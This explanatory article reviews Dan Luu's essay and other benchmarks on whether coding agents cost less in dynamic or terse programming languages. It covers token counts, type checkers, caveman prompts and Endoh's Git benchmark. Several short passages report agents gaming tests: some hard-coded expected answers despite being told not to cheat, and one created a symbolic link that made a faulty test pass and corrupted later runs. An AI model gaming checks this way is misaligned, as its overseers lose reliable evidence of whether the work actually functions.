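# Dan Luu on which programming languages suit coding agents best

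## The essay and the claim it tests

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code in a loop, using tools such as a shell and a compiler. Providers measure its usage in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. In August 2026 the programmer and blogger Dan Luu published "What's the best programming language for coding agents?", an essay testing a claim he kept seeing people cite. The claim is that agents use fewer tokens, and so cost less, in dynamic languages such as Python and Ruby than in static languages such as Rust and Go. Static languages check the types of data before a program runs, while dynamic languages check them as it runs. In a bolder version of the claim, the tersest languages are best. Luu had agents write two fairly large programs in many languages, a decoder for the zstd compression format and a clone of the document converter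 Pandoc, and compared the cost of each run with the correctness of the result. The claim did not hold in general. Dynamic languages had an advantage in one of the settings he tried but no clear advantage in the others, and obscure terse languages tended to do badly. He found only weak evidence that a popular language is the best choice.

Luu has written about measurement for years. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, singled out a 2017 study in which Luu used a high-speed camera to time how long computers from four decades took to display a character after a keypress. Luu found that an Apple IIe from 1983 responded faster than far newer machines. He says in *About danluu.com* that his blog gets millions of hits a month. He came to software from hardware, where he thinks benchmarking is more mature. His July 2026 post *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other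 notes on agentic coding* draws on some months of heavy AI use.

Luu suggests that the language essay can also serve as part 8 of a series of exercises on benchmarking and experimental design that he began in 2024. Each exercise presents a published benchmark or a popular belief, asks the reader what is wrong with it, and then gives Luu's answer. He generally picks a claim only after meeting it many times. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* covers a table of computer speeds that programmers memorise, two leaderboards for coding agents, and the belief that all-season tyres lose their grip in the cold. In a footnote to part 7, Luu had already written that the popular result about languages "didn't replicate for non-trivial tasks", though he had spent about a minute prompting an agent to set up the test and found several faults as soon as he looked at the output. He fixed many more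 before publishing the essay, and expects that others remain.

Luu's aim was modest enough that some of these problems don't undermine it. A few fair counterexamples can refute a general claim, but proving one would take many tasks, because the ranking of languages can change from one task to the next. Two tasks can therefore undermine the claim that "dynamic languages are cheaper", but they can't establish whether Python or Go is the better choice. Luu had also recorded a prediction in advance, giving 95% odds that the claim would fail. He had seen something similar with "caveman mode", which makes models answer in clipped phrases to save tokens. It saved a lot on trivial questions, but the savings vanished on longer work. Because the result matched his expectations and came from test set-ups he did not fully trust, there is good reason to compare it with other people's measurements.

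### How the claim spread

The claim comes largely from a blog post that Martin Alderson published in January 2026. Alderson wondered which languages would most slowly fill the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. He counted the tokens in short published solutions to the same problems and found that C, the wordiest language in his comparison, used 2.6 times as many as Clojure, the tersest. He described the exercise as an interesting look and not a scientific study.

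People repeated the 2.6 figure more readily than the warning. By 12 January, a link note with the same title as Alderson's post, *Which programming languages are most token-efficient?* (2026), had quoted the figure and praised the post as short and thoughtful. In August, *Language Plasticity is More Important Than Ever* (Wilson, 2026) repeated it on the D programming language's blog, in an article about how a language affects the cost of using a model. When Luu searched for "dynamic vs static language token cost", Google's AI summary cited Alderson and opened with the statement that dynamic languages "generally have a lower LLM token cost" because leaving out type declarations makes code more compact.

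Alderson had counted tokens in existing programs, whereas the summary was about the cost of using a model. He had partly made that connection himself, reasoning that if code filled 80% of the context window, a terser language would allow a longer session. But he assumed the 80% figure and ran no sessions.

The other comparison Luu found did run them. In March 2026, for *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Yusuke Endoh had Anthropic's coding agent write a small version of the version-control program Git in 13 languages. Ruby, Python and JavaScript came out fastest and cheapest. Endoh helps to develop Ruby, and told readers to keep that bias in mind. He also limited his conclusion to "prototyping-scale tasks". The headline of InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) omits this limit, but the article gives the size of the programs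 and notes that Endoh did not measure code quality or maintainability.

Luu's essay had a similar reception. TLDR (2026), a newsletter for programmers, listed it on 11 August. The issue's preview line said that dynamic languages often need fewer tokens, which is the claim Luu was disputing. The fuller summary added that static languages can match or overtake them on more complex projects. A reader of Luu's draft had proposed that idea too, and Luu had judged that his two tasks did not support it.

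### Where an agent's tokens go

An agent's session starts with a written task. The harness, which is the software around the model (such as Codex or Claude Code), sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, perhaps to open a file or run the compiler. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript back to the model. Endoh calls each of these round trips a turn. Because the transcript goes back to the model at every turn, an early mistake uses tokens when the agent makes it and when the agent repairs it, and it adds slightly to token use on each later turn while it stays in the transcript.

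Reading therefore outweighs writing by a long way. Dolezal (2026), in *Your coding agent budget pays for context, not code*, reports a test in which Claude Code and Codex re-created 60 past changes to the code behind the scheduling service cal.com. Over the 112 usable sessions, Claude Code took in about 198 tokens for every token it produced, and Codex 134. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently read, so the split in dollars is less extreme:

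| Activity | Share of cost, both agents |
|---|---|
| Planning | 36% |
| Gathering context | 31% |
| Writing code, with the builds and tests around it | 26% |
| Communicating with the user | 7% |

These shares come from Dosu, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells a service that supplies agents with context. They also vary widely by agent, with code accounting for 13% of the cost in Claude Code and 48% in Codex. Much of the context an agent gathers is also source code, which would be shorter in a terser language, so 26% understates the share of the cost that program length can affect. Still, a language that halves the length of a program does not halve the cost of the session.

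The effort level sets how much work the model and harness put into a task. Luu compared "medium" with "ultra", and most of the Pandoc runs at "ultra" took more than 12 hours. Holdout tests are tests that the agent never sees. An agent that can see every test may write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers, and some of Luu's agents did so even when told not to cheat. Scoring the program on holdout tests shows whether it works on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

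### Types

A value's type is the kind of thing it is, such as a number, a piece of text or a list. Suppose a function adds tax to a price, and another line passes it the text "twelve" instead of the number 12. In Java or Rust, the compiler reports the line as an error and doesn't build the program. In Python or Ruby, the program starts normally and fails when it reaches that line, which may happen in the first test or a year later.

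Static checking often requires the programmer to write more. A Java programmer states the type of each argument and of the result, where a Ruby programmer just names the arguments. But some static languages, such as Haskell and F#, have type inference, which means the compiler works out most types from how the code uses each value, so the programmer can leave them out. In Alderson's count, these two languages were nearly as compact as the tersest dynamic ones. A Python programmer can also add type annotations and run a separate checker, such as mypy, before the program starts. Endoh tested Python with and without the type checking. Any comparison of "static" with "dynamic" languages therefore mixes at least two differences: when the checking happens and how much the programmer has to write for it.

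### Four meanings of "best"

People in this debate have used "best" to mean four different things. A language may give shorter programs, measured in tokens of finished source code. It may let the agent use fewer tokens over a whole session, counting everything it reads and writes. The programs may be more correct, or they may be easier to maintain.

An invented example shows how these measures can favor different languages. An agent has to write a program that totals a bank statement by month. In a terse language the finished program takes 400 tokens, but the agent writes that language poorly and produces four complete versions (1,600 tokens), along with 900 tokens of error messages and 5,500 of reasoning, for a total of 8,000. In a wordier language the program takes 900 tokens, and the agent needs only one correction of 100 tokens, 300 tokens of compiler output and 2,700 of reasoning, for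 a total of 4,000. On 20 holdout tests, though, the terse program passes 19 and the wordy one 17, because the wordy one doesn't handle refunds. A year later the bank adds a currency to every amount. The wordier language's compiler lists each line that the change breaks, and the agent finishes in 1,500 tokens. In the terse language it uses 3,000 searching for those lines. The terse language therefore does better on program length and tests passed, while the wordier one uses fewer tokens both to write the program and to change it later.

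In real sessions, a count of the finished program also misses work the agent did along the way. Endoh's Haskell programs were about as short as the Ruby ones but cost about twice as much to produce, apparently because the model reasoned for longer. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, found that agents repeatedly wrote code that would not compile in less familiar languages, and revised solutions that already passed.

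Alderson measured the first of the four, and Endoh mainly the second. Luu measured the second and third together, plotting cost against correctness. Maintenance has had the least attention, and Luu lists it among the questions that public data leave unanswered. Wilson argues that D should save an agent many small edits during maintenance because it uses a dot to access the members of both values and pointers. In C++, a programmer who turns a value into a pointer must also change the punctuation wherever the code uses its members. The argument is plausible, but Wilson does not measure the saving.

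### Two intuitions about types

Endoh's post opens with slogans from two opposing sides: static typing prevents bugs that the model hallucinates, and leaving out type annotations saves tokens. Both describe real effects.

One argument for leaving types out is that annotations use tokens, both when the agent writes them and whenever it reads the file, and take up space in the context window that other code could use. Another is that the agent will run tests anyway. Endoh argues that type errors are among the easiest bugs to find and fix, and that an agent that often made them would probably make logical errors at a similar rate, which a type checker would not prevent.

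In favor of typed languages, a compiler can report a misspelled name or an invented method within seconds, with the line number, before any test runs. Without that report, the agent may learn of the mistake only from a puzzling failure much later, and use far more tokens finding the cause than the type annotations would have taken. Wilson adds that if a declaration shows that a function takes a list of integers, the model doesn't have to work that out from the surrounding code. Alderson, whose numbers people cite in support of dynamic languages, also saw "an awful lot of benefits" in typed ones for this kind of work.

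Many people hold this second view. In *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time*, Nazarova (2026) lists GitHub's annual report on software development, the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and, more tentatively, Willison. On 12 November 2026, a Google search for "static typing for coding agents" returned an AI overview with the claim that agents tip the old trade-off "heavily in favor of statically typed languages". Luu had searched a few months earlier with different words and found a general statement in favor of dynamic typing, though it concerned only token cost.

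The two intuitions can both be true. Annotations can lengthen every program a little while the compiler prevents an occasional serious mistake, and which effect is larger depends on how often agents make such mistakes and how long they take to recover. Using a compiler also adds work. Luu has watched Codex repeatedly call Rust's build tool with the wrong arguments and lose a decent amount of time on it.

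GitHub's case for types includes the finding that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type errors. Nazarova notes that this figure describes the errors that stop a typed program from building, not whether agents finish more tasks with types. Her company, Evil Martians, compared results on real repository issues in ten languages and found that, at equal difficulty, agents solved about 65% in both typed and dynamic languages. The company also ran agents 104 times on one Ruby application, with and without added type checking. Agents told to use a checker solved 57% to 61% of the tasks and spent 20% to 28% of their time on checking, while those working in plain Ruby solved 58%. In the company's own runs on Ruby and Rust, type errors accounted for less than 1% of the time, so a type checker could save very little rework on that kind of work.

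## Counting tokens in finished programs

Alderson took his programs from Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers solve the same small tasks in as many languages as they can. The site has over a thousand tasks and contributions in nearly 1,000 languages. He had Claude Code suggest 19 popular languages, find the tasks with a solution in all of them, and run those solutions through a copy of the tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-4. He left out TypeScript because Rosetta Code has so few TypeScript solutions.

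Clojure averaged 109 tokens, so the 2.6-fold gap would put C at about 280. Most of the dynamic languages used few tokens, with JavaScript using the most among them. Haskell and F#, which are static, used almost as few as the tersest dynamic languages, so static checking by itself did not make programs long. In a later comparison, Alderson found that the choice of web framework mattered even more than the choice of language.

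Readers asked about APL, a language from the 1960s in which a single symbol can reverse a whole list. Alderson reran the count on a smaller set of tasks, and APL came fourth with an average of 110 tokens. Another reader suggested J, a descendant of APL that uses only the characters on an ordinary keyboard. J averaged 70 tokens, the fewest of any language in the count. Alderson called this "nearly half" of Clojure's 109, though it is closer to two-thirds.

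He warned of "many, many potential limits and biases" in the data and the approach. One likely source of bias is the volunteers who wrote Rosetta Code's programs. They had different ideas of good style, and someone who contributes in a terse language may enjoy making a program as short as possible. An agent asked for working software may write the same language quite differently.

### How a tokenizer splits code

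A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives a number for each one. To build a vocabulary like GPT-4's, developers start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. They find the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, add the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeat this many thousands of times. Common words and scraps of code end up as single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several.

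Character count is a poor guide to token count. The word "function" is a single token in GPT-4's vocabulary, so Rust's abbreviation "fn" cannot use fewer tokens. In *Beyond Human-Readable*, Ustynov (2026) repeats another writer's observation that "fn" is less efficient than "function".

APL's token count suffers badly because a single APL symbol can use more than one token. To make a list of ten whole numbers, an APL programmer writes ⍳10 and a J programmer writes i.10. The APL version is one character shorter, but a computer stores ⍳ as three bytes. The symbol is so rare in ordinary text that the tokenizer may never have learned to join those bytes, so ⍳ can use two or three tokens. J's "i" and "." belong to ASCII, the basic character set of English text and most code. Each ASCII character takes one byte, and every byte is in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so an ASCII character never uses more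 than one token. Common combinations share one. Alderson gave the same explanation for APL's fourth place.

Layout uses tokens too. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 100,000 source files in each of several languages and removed the indentation, line breaks and spaces that the language does not need. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, this cut the token count by 14.7% for Java, 13.2% for both C++ and C#, and only 4.0% for Python, because indentation and line breaks are part of Python's grammar. The savings were larger on short exercises, averaging 34.9% for Java and 6.5% for Python across ten models. Some of the difference between languages in a count like Alderson's may therefore be white space, which a simple program can remove before a model reads the code and restore afterwards.

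The savings also depended on the tokenizer. Removing only the line breaks from Java code saved 18.7% of the tokens for Claude 3.7 but 8.4% for GPT-4o. Alderson's ratios come from one tokenizer, and they might differ with another.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether the models could work with code that had its formatting removed. Each model had to fill in a missing section of a program. The largest drop in success rate was 4.2 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. But the models still wrote neatly formatted code, so their output could shrink by only about 2.5%. A detailed instruction to leave out the formatting cut GPT-4o's output by 27% on average. The same instruction led Gemini 1.5 to delete spaces that the grammar requires, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

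### From program length to session cost

Alderson's count leaves out an agent's reasoning, error messages and discarded versions. Wu and colleagues studied sessions that included this work, on programming-contest problems, and found that the choice of language significantly affected how many tokens agents produced. A program's length also doesn't show whether an agent could have written it. J had the shortest programs in Alderson's count, but it was among the obscure languages that did poorly when Luu had agents write a zstd decoder.

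Luu's main objection is to the size of the tasks. If J needs 70 tokens and Clojure 109, he writes, the problem "isn't much of a problem at all", and much of the work may be printing the answer. Very small programs can also exaggerate the differences between languages. A C program needs a line to import the printing functions and a few more to declare where execution starts, whether it has 20 lines or 20,000. C also has no built-in lookup table, so a short solution may have to include one, whereas a large program would reuse the same one throughout. The 2.6-fold gap might therefore narrow as programs grow, but Rosetta Code's tasks are too small to test this.

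Even if the gap stayed at 2.6, the cost of a session would rise by less. Take a session in Clojure, and let *p* be the share of its tokens that are program text. Suppose the agent now does the same job in a language whose programs are 2.6 times as long, and everything else about the session stays the same. The size of the new session, relative to the old one, is

(1 − *p*) + 2.6*p* = 1 + 1.6*p*

If program text is 80% of the Clojure session, as Alderson assumes for the context window, the new session is 1 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.28 times as large. If it is 10%, a figure chosen for illustration, the factor is 1.16. Dolezal's 26% for writing code, including the builds and tests around it, would give a factor of 1.42, but this is a rough estimate because the 26% is a share of dollars and leaves out the code that agents read.

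The ratio also depends on which session is 80% code. If it is the one in the wordier language, switching to Clojure reduces the session to 20% + 80%/2.6, or about 51% of its original size. The wordier session is then 1.97 times as large as the Clojure one, not 2.28.

The bigger assumption is that the rest of the session uses the same number of tokens in either language. Suppose a Clojure session uses 100,000 tokens, of which 10,000 are program text, and the same session in the wordier language would use 116,000. If the agent is less fluent in Clojure, and its reasoning and corrections grow by 18%, from 90,000 tokens to 106,000, the saving is gone. When program text is 80% of the session, the other work would have to grow more than sevenfold to cancel the saving. A terse language can therefore be relied on to save tokens only if code makes up most of the session.

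Luu predicted that any advantage for dynamic languages would "at best, get diluted as the problem gets larger". Larger problems usually need longer programs, so this happens only if the rest of the agent's work grows faster than the code. That is plausible for a difficult program, where an agent may reread files and run tests many times to change a few lines, but it may not be true of a long, simple one.

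### Caveman mode

Luu based his prediction on caveman mode, a set of instructions to answer in clipped phrases. Its documentation claims token savings of 65% in some places and 75% in others, and a threefold gain in speed. According to *juliusbrussee-caveman*, pantheon-org's review of the project's benchmarks, one of the project's tests gives a model ten fixed developer tasks, such as explaining something or fixing a bug. It runs each task three times with and without the instructions and compares the median number of output tokens. The model gives a single reply in each run, with no agent loop.

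Luu's own runs, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, all used larger tasks, so the large savings on trivial questions come from other people's tests. One task was to speed up the compression code from the program bzip2 in WebAssembly, a format that web browsers can run, and another was to do the same for its decompression code. The third was to write a program that plays the card game Lost Cities and takes no more than 10 milliseconds per move. Luu spent about 15 seconds prompting an agent to set up each task, and started with GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort level.

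On the first task, the first caveman run cost $12.10 and the first ordinary run cost $23.10. After two runs of each, the averages were $12.45 and $40.38, a saving of 69%, much as advertised. The second ordinary run had cost nearly $58, enough to skew the average of such a small sample. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, and the saving was down to 26%.

Luu also had GPT-5.5 estimate the probability that caveman mode was really better on each measure:

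| Task | Better result | Lower cost | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization 1 | 96% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| Optimization 2 | 17% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| Game AI | 4% | 79% | 73% |

With this model, caveman mode was almost certainly cheaper on both optimization tasks, but it probably gave worse results on two of the three tasks. Luu then tried GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at every effort level. The pattern varied by task, model and effort level, and he thought the average difference was too small to make caveman mode worth using. In his later essay, he says that the big gains "go away" on problems that take more than a few tokens. That is fair for savings of 65% or 75%, but caveman mode still saved about a quarter on one of his own tasks.

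Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, found similar results on a larger set of real tasks. He ran Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5 on issues from real software projects, once with the caveman instructions and once without. Over 92 usable pairs, the instructions cut output tokens by 14% and cost by 12%. The agent resolved 90.2% of the issues with them and 93.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. On about a third of the issues the instructions increased token use, and on one they doubled it. In that case the agent without the instructions fixed the bug and stopped after 24 tool calls. The caveman agent made the same fix, then searched the rest of the code and edited a second file that didn't need it, making 69 calls in total.

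Cavaglione attributes the modest saving to how little prose agents write. Only 13% of the ordinary agent's output was prose, and the rest was commands, file contents and code, which the instructions do not shorten. He concludes that caveman mode did about as well as it could. But his averages suggest that more than half of the saving came from the agent doing less work. Prose fell by roughly 800 tokens per run while total output fell by 2,100, and the agent took 39 turns on average instead of 42.

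This also shows a weakness in Luu's comparison with programming languages. Caveman mode shortens the prose, which is a small part of what an agent writes, while a terse language shortens the code, which may be a much larger part. The caveman results are a good reason to distrust savings measured on tiny tasks, but they don't show how much a terse language would save.

### Compact notation in agent sessions

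Tests of compact data formats come closer, because these formats shorten material that agents have to read and sometimes write. Alderson mentions one of them, TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation), as a precedent for his question about languages. TOON represents structured data in fewer tokens than JSON, the usual format, whose quotation marks, commas and braces add to the count.

In Ustynov's experiment, shortening the text increased total token use. He wrote the same 200 log entries from an imaginary online shop in several formats and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 five questions about them. Replacing plain descriptions with short codes cut the file by 17%, from 8,072 tokens to 6,695. But the session grew 67%, from 18,900 tokens to 31,600, as the model worked out what the codes meant. It answered all five questions correctly either way, and took 1 minute 36 seconds with the plain English file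 and 7 minutes with the compressed one. Ustynov ran only one session per format, though, and Luu's $58 run is a reason not to put much weight on the exact size of the increase.

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) had far more data. Agents using 11 models searched files that described a database and then wrote queries for it. The TOON files were about 25% smaller than files in YAML, a common format that relies on indentation. Yet the agents used an average of 17,625 tokens with TOON and 12,729 with YAML, or 38% more. McMillan also reports an average ratio of 1.18 between the two formats, so the typical increase may be nearer 18%. TOON puts more on each line, so each search result returned more text. Some models also tried search patterns from more familiar formats before finding the right one. In the worst case, Claude Haiku needed 16 searches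 for something it found in 3 with YAML.

Not every model had this trouble. DeepSeek used 10% fewer tokens with TOON than with YAML, and Claude Opus made few repeated searches, although its sessions were still longer. Markdown, though a familiar format, used 60% more tokens than YAML because its wordy tables made each search result longer.

In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested reading and writing compact formats separately. They tried TOON and a similar format, TRON, on four sets of tasks in which models call outside tools, using five configurations of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). When the models only had to read the compact formats and could still write JSON, total token use fell by 2% to 18% with TOON and by up to 27% with TRON. Accuracy usually fell too. The largest drop averaged over the four sets of tasks was 14 percentage points, but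 on part of one set, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% with JSON to 53% with TOON.

When the models had to write the compact formats as well as read them, three of the configurations still saved 1% to 10% of tokens on average. But Qwen3-32B, which had saved the most when it only had to read them, now used 8% to 11% more tokens than with JSON in three of the four combinations of format and reasoning mode. The extra tokens came mainly from tasks that took several turns. If the model made a mistake in the unfamiliar notation, the software could not parse its request. The model then had to try again, which used more tokens than the compact format had saved. A coding agent also has to try again when the compiler rejects its code.

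## Agents writing a small program in many languages

Measuring an agent's retries as well as its finished code requires running whole sessions and recording what they cost. Endoh did this by having Claude Code write his small version of Git, which he thought would make a good task because Linus Torvalds built the original in two weeks. In the first phase, the agent started from an empty directory with a one-line prompt: "Read SPEC-v1.txt, implement it, and make sure test-v1.sh passes." It wrote four commands, which create a repository, select files, save a snapshot of them and list past snapshots. In the second phase, it added commands to check the state of the files, compare versions, return to an old snapshot and reset the repository.

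Git labels each snapshot with a hash, a short code that it calculates from the contents. Some languages include the standard hash functions and others need an outside library, so Endoh specified a custom hash to keep libraries out of the comparison.

He tested 13 languages in 15 configurations. The two extra configurations were Python with full type annotations, which the agent had to check with mypy in strict mode, and Ruby with type signatures, which it had to check with Steep. Claude Opus 4.6, at high effort, wrote the program 20 times in each configuration. The 300 programs took two phases each, for a total of 600 runs. Anthropic supported the work with six months of free use under a program for open-source developers.

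These are the averages, with cost and total time covering both phases and lines of code counted at the end:

| Configuration | Types | Cost | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | dynamic | $0.36 | 33 s | 40 s | 73 s | 219 |
| Python | dynamic | $0.38 | 33 s | 42 s | 75 s | 235 |
| JavaScript | dynamic | $0.39 | 36 s | 45 s | 81 s | 248 |
| Go | static | $0.50 | 48 s | 54 s | 102 s | 324 |
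| Java | static | $0.50 | 64 s | 51 s | 115 s | 303 |
| Rust | static | $0.54 | 54 s | 60 s | 114 s | 303 |
| Perl | dynamic | $0.55 | 84 s | 46 s | 130 s | 315 |
| Python with mypy | checked | $0.57 | 53 s | 73 s | 125 s | 326 |
| OCaml | static | $0.58 | 81 s | 47 s | 128 s | 216 |
| Lua | dynamic | $0.58 | 96 s | 47 s | 144 s | 398 |
| Scheme | dynamic | $0.60 | 67 s | 64 s | 131 s | 310 |
| TypeScript | static | $0.62 | 70 s | 63 s | 133 s | 310 |
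| C | static | $0.74 | 65 s | 91 s | 156 s | 517 |
| Haskell | static | $0.74 | 74 s | 100 s | 174 s | 224 |
| Ruby with Steep | checked | $0.84 | 105 s | 82 s | 187 s | 304 |

Endoh summarized static languages as 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. Measured against Ruby, the 1.4 fits Go, but the 2.6 matches the time for Ruby with Steep, a dynamic language with a type checker added. Haskell, the slowest static language, took 2.4 times as long as Ruby and cost 2.1 times as much.

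Endoh also wrote that dynamic languages were "consistently faster and more stable". That is true of Ruby, Python and JavaScript, but Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamic, and each cost more than Go, Java or Rust. Those three averaged $0.58 and 135 seconds, while the seven static languages averaged $0.60 and 132 seconds. So even if the experiment has no faults, it is better evidence for Ruby, Python and JavaScript than for dynamic languages as a class.

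The lead of those three is too large to be luck. Ruby's total time had a standard deviation of about 4 seconds. With 20 trials, the average is uncertain by roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of 20, or about 1 second for Ruby. Go's times varied much more, with a standard deviation of 37 seconds, so its average of 102 seconds is uncertain by about 8. Ruby's average is 28 seconds lower than Go's, which is more than three times Go's uncertainty. Rust's average is uncertain by about 12 seconds and Java's by about 8, so the order of Go, Rust and Java could easily change if the test were repeated.

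### Endoh's explanations

Endoh didn't think a single cause explained the results. He considered types, program length, functional style, difficulties specific to some languages (memory management in C, ownership rules in Rust), and how much code in each language the model had seen in training.

Program length explains some of the difference in cost. C had by far the longest programs and was among the most expensive languages. But OCaml, which had the shortest programs, cost 61% more than Ruby, whose programs were three lines longer. Go needed 50% more lines than OCaml but cost less. Endoh attributed OCaml's and Haskell's costs to longer reasoning.

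Setup also explains part of the gap. A project in Rust or TypeScript normally needs a configuration file that names the project and its settings, whereas the Ruby, Python and JavaScript agents only had to produce one file. An agent does that extra work once, at the start. In the first phase, the seven static languages averaged 65 seconds and the three leaders 34, a ratio of 1.9. In the second phase, when the projects already existed, they averaged 67 and 42 seconds, a ratio of 1.6. Agents added about as many lines in the second phase as they had written in the first, so the gap did not shrink merely because there was less to write.

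Not every language followed this pattern. C and Haskell fell further behind in the second phase. Perl and Lua programs don't normally need a configuration file either, yet their first phases were among the slowest, at 84 and 96 seconds, and their second phases took under 50. Something other than project files must have slowed them at the start. One possibility, which Endoh didn't test, is the custom hash. Peter Marreck, commenting on Endoh's post, suggested that Elixir, which did poorly in two extra trials, has trouble imitating the fixed-size numbers of lower-level languages. If the hash depends on such numbers, agents writing in several other languages would have had to work around the same problem in the first phase and could have reused the solution in the second.

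His preferred explanation for the leaders includes familiarity, since models have seen far more Python, Ruby and JavaScript than Scheme or Haskell. Clojure and Scheme both enclose nearly everything in parentheses, and Bruce Hauman, who programs in Clojure, expected any such language to do badly unless the harness helps the agent repair unbalanced parentheses. People who use less common languages have probably built such aids for themselves, but Endoh's agents had none.

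### The overhead of type checkers

The most useful part of the benchmark for judging the effect of types is the pair of configurations that add a type checker to Python and Ruby. Adding a checker comes closer to changing only one thing, while Go and Ruby differ in dozens of ways. Mypy made the Python runs 1.6 times slower in the first phase and 1.7 times slower in the second. Steep made the Ruby runs 3.2 and 2.0 times slower. Over both phases, mypy raised the cost by half and Steep more than doubled it.

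Writing the annotations can't account for most of this difference, because the programs grew by about 39% in both languages, yet Steep was far more expensive. In the first phase, adding Steep to Ruby raised the number of turns from 6 to 20, while adding mypy to Python raised it only from 6 to 9. Endoh suggests that the model has learned mypy better than Steep. That fits these figures, because an agent that hasn't learned a tool well has to run it, read the errors and try again. According to InfoQ, Endoh also attributes the difference to the model thinking harder about type constraints, but his post mentions heavy thinking only for OCaml and Haskell.

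JavaScript and TypeScript make a similar pair, since TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types. TypeScript cost 59% more and took 64% longer than JavaScript, and its programs were 25% longer. The agent again needed about twice as many turns in the first phase.

These measurements show how much work checking adds when it has almost nothing to catch. Plain Python and plain Ruby passed every run, so a checker had no recorded failures to prevent. Endoh accepts that untested parts of the dynamically typed programs may contain type errors. The overhead also looks large because the job was so short. On an existing Ruby application, Evil Martians' agents spent at most 28% of their time on checking, whereas in Endoh's runs Steep added more time than the rest of the work took.

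### Luu's audit

Readers quickly raised doubts about the tests. In a discussion of Endoh's post on the programmers' forum Lobsters, one reader called the test suite "very bare bones and happy path focused", meaning that it mostly checked what happens when nothing goes wrong. In an appendix to his August essay, Luu looked at what the tests had run and found that one of them had been checking the wrong program.

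Each agent worked in its own folder inside a shared folder named "generated". The tests ran the agent's program using the path `../minigit`, where the two dots mean the folder one level up. One test used `../../minigit` instead, which went up one level too far, to the shared folder. The program wasn't there, so the test failed regardless of the agent's code.

The first Go agent got around the problem by creating a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another file, in the shared folder where the test was looking. The link pointed to the agent's own program, so the test passed. But the link remained after the agent finished, so in every later run, in every language, that test ran the first Go agent's program instead of the one it should have checked. Endoh had let the agents act without asking permission and had put them inside Docker, software that isolates programs from the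 rest of a computer. This protected his machine, but it did not stop one agent from changing files that affected the next.

Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Luu found that the Rust failures happened before the Go agent made its link, when the faulty path did not yet point to anything. He rescored the Rust programs with the path pointing to their own executables, and they all passed. In one of the failed runs, the agent had written that the tests were wrong. Endoh took this for a hallucination, since every other Rust trial had succeeded. It now looks as if the agent was right, and the other Rust trials passed because the faulty test ran a Go program instead of theirs.

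Luu also found two tests that pass whatever value they are checking. In one, the script returns to an old snapshot, saves a new one and then looks for a record that the new snapshot follows from the old. It reports a pass whether or not it finds the record. The test can only fail if the command to save a snapshot fails altogether, so it wouldn't catch a program that records the history wrongly.

A broader weakness is that the agents could see all the tests, and Endoh had no holdout tests to check their work afterwards. Many of the programs passed every test but left out large parts of the specification. Luu suggests that the agents may have worked out what the tests required and stopped there, or that the tests may have been easy to pass. He has seen deliberate cheating on visible tests in his own work, but the missing features in Endoh's programs don't show which of the two happened. Luu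 also makes the minor point that Endoh's runs used slightly different versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.66 to 2.1.68.

### Which results survive

The argument about failures no longer holds, because without the Rust failures the only evidence for it is one failed Haskell run out of 40, which Luu doesn't explain. Endoh had made the argument cautiously, saying that the pattern might be a coincidence, but that types don't prevent all bugs and that Rust and Haskell both have unusual and demanding concepts. The blog post *Which Programming Language Should You Use with Claude Code?* was less careful. It observed that every failure was in a static language, and speculated that types might sometimes cause "cascading failures" in what a model writes.

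The passes are less informative too, because after the link appeared, the faulty test didn't show whether a Python or Java program could do what the test required. Luu reports rescoring only Rust. The benchmark therefore gives no good reason to rank the languages by correctness.

The cost and time results are more reliable. A run that came before the link should have failed the faulty test, and only three runs failed, so probably very few agents lost time to the missing program. Those few may have contributed to the unusually wide spread in Rust's results, because an agent may try many things before giving up on a test it can't pass. Nearly all the other agents worked under the same faulty conditions, whatever their language. One misdirected test and two that could hardly fail seem unlikely to explain why Ruby, Python and JavaScript were at least 20 seconds faster, with so little variation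 between trials.

The figures measure only the cost of passing a thin set of tests, which an agent can do without building everything in the specification. If agents left out more in one language than in another, neither the costs nor the program lengths can be compared fairly. Luu does not break down these omissions by language, so the size and direction of this bias are unknown. An agent that skips difficult features also spends a larger share of its session on setup and routine checks, which were a larger burden in static languages.

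Endoh limited his conclusion to prototypes, but a critic in the Lobsters discussion of his post thought even that was too broad for programs this small, and asked how many useful prototypes have 200 lines. Another participant defended the narrow design because it produced a clear result about cost and avoided the arguments people would have over any measure of code quality. Endoh agreed that static typing might do better at a larger scale and said someone should test it, but he thought it would be quite hard to design a large task fair to 15 languages.

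Go cost 14 cents, or 39%, more than Ruby on this task, but the difference on a larger job depends on whether that extra cost is fixed or grows with the amount of work. If most of it was a fixed cost of setting up the project, it would add less than 1% to a job that costs $20 in Ruby. If Go costs 39% more on all work, the same job would cost nearly $28. The gap narrowed in the second phase, which suggests that part of it was fixed, but two short phases are not enough to tell how much.

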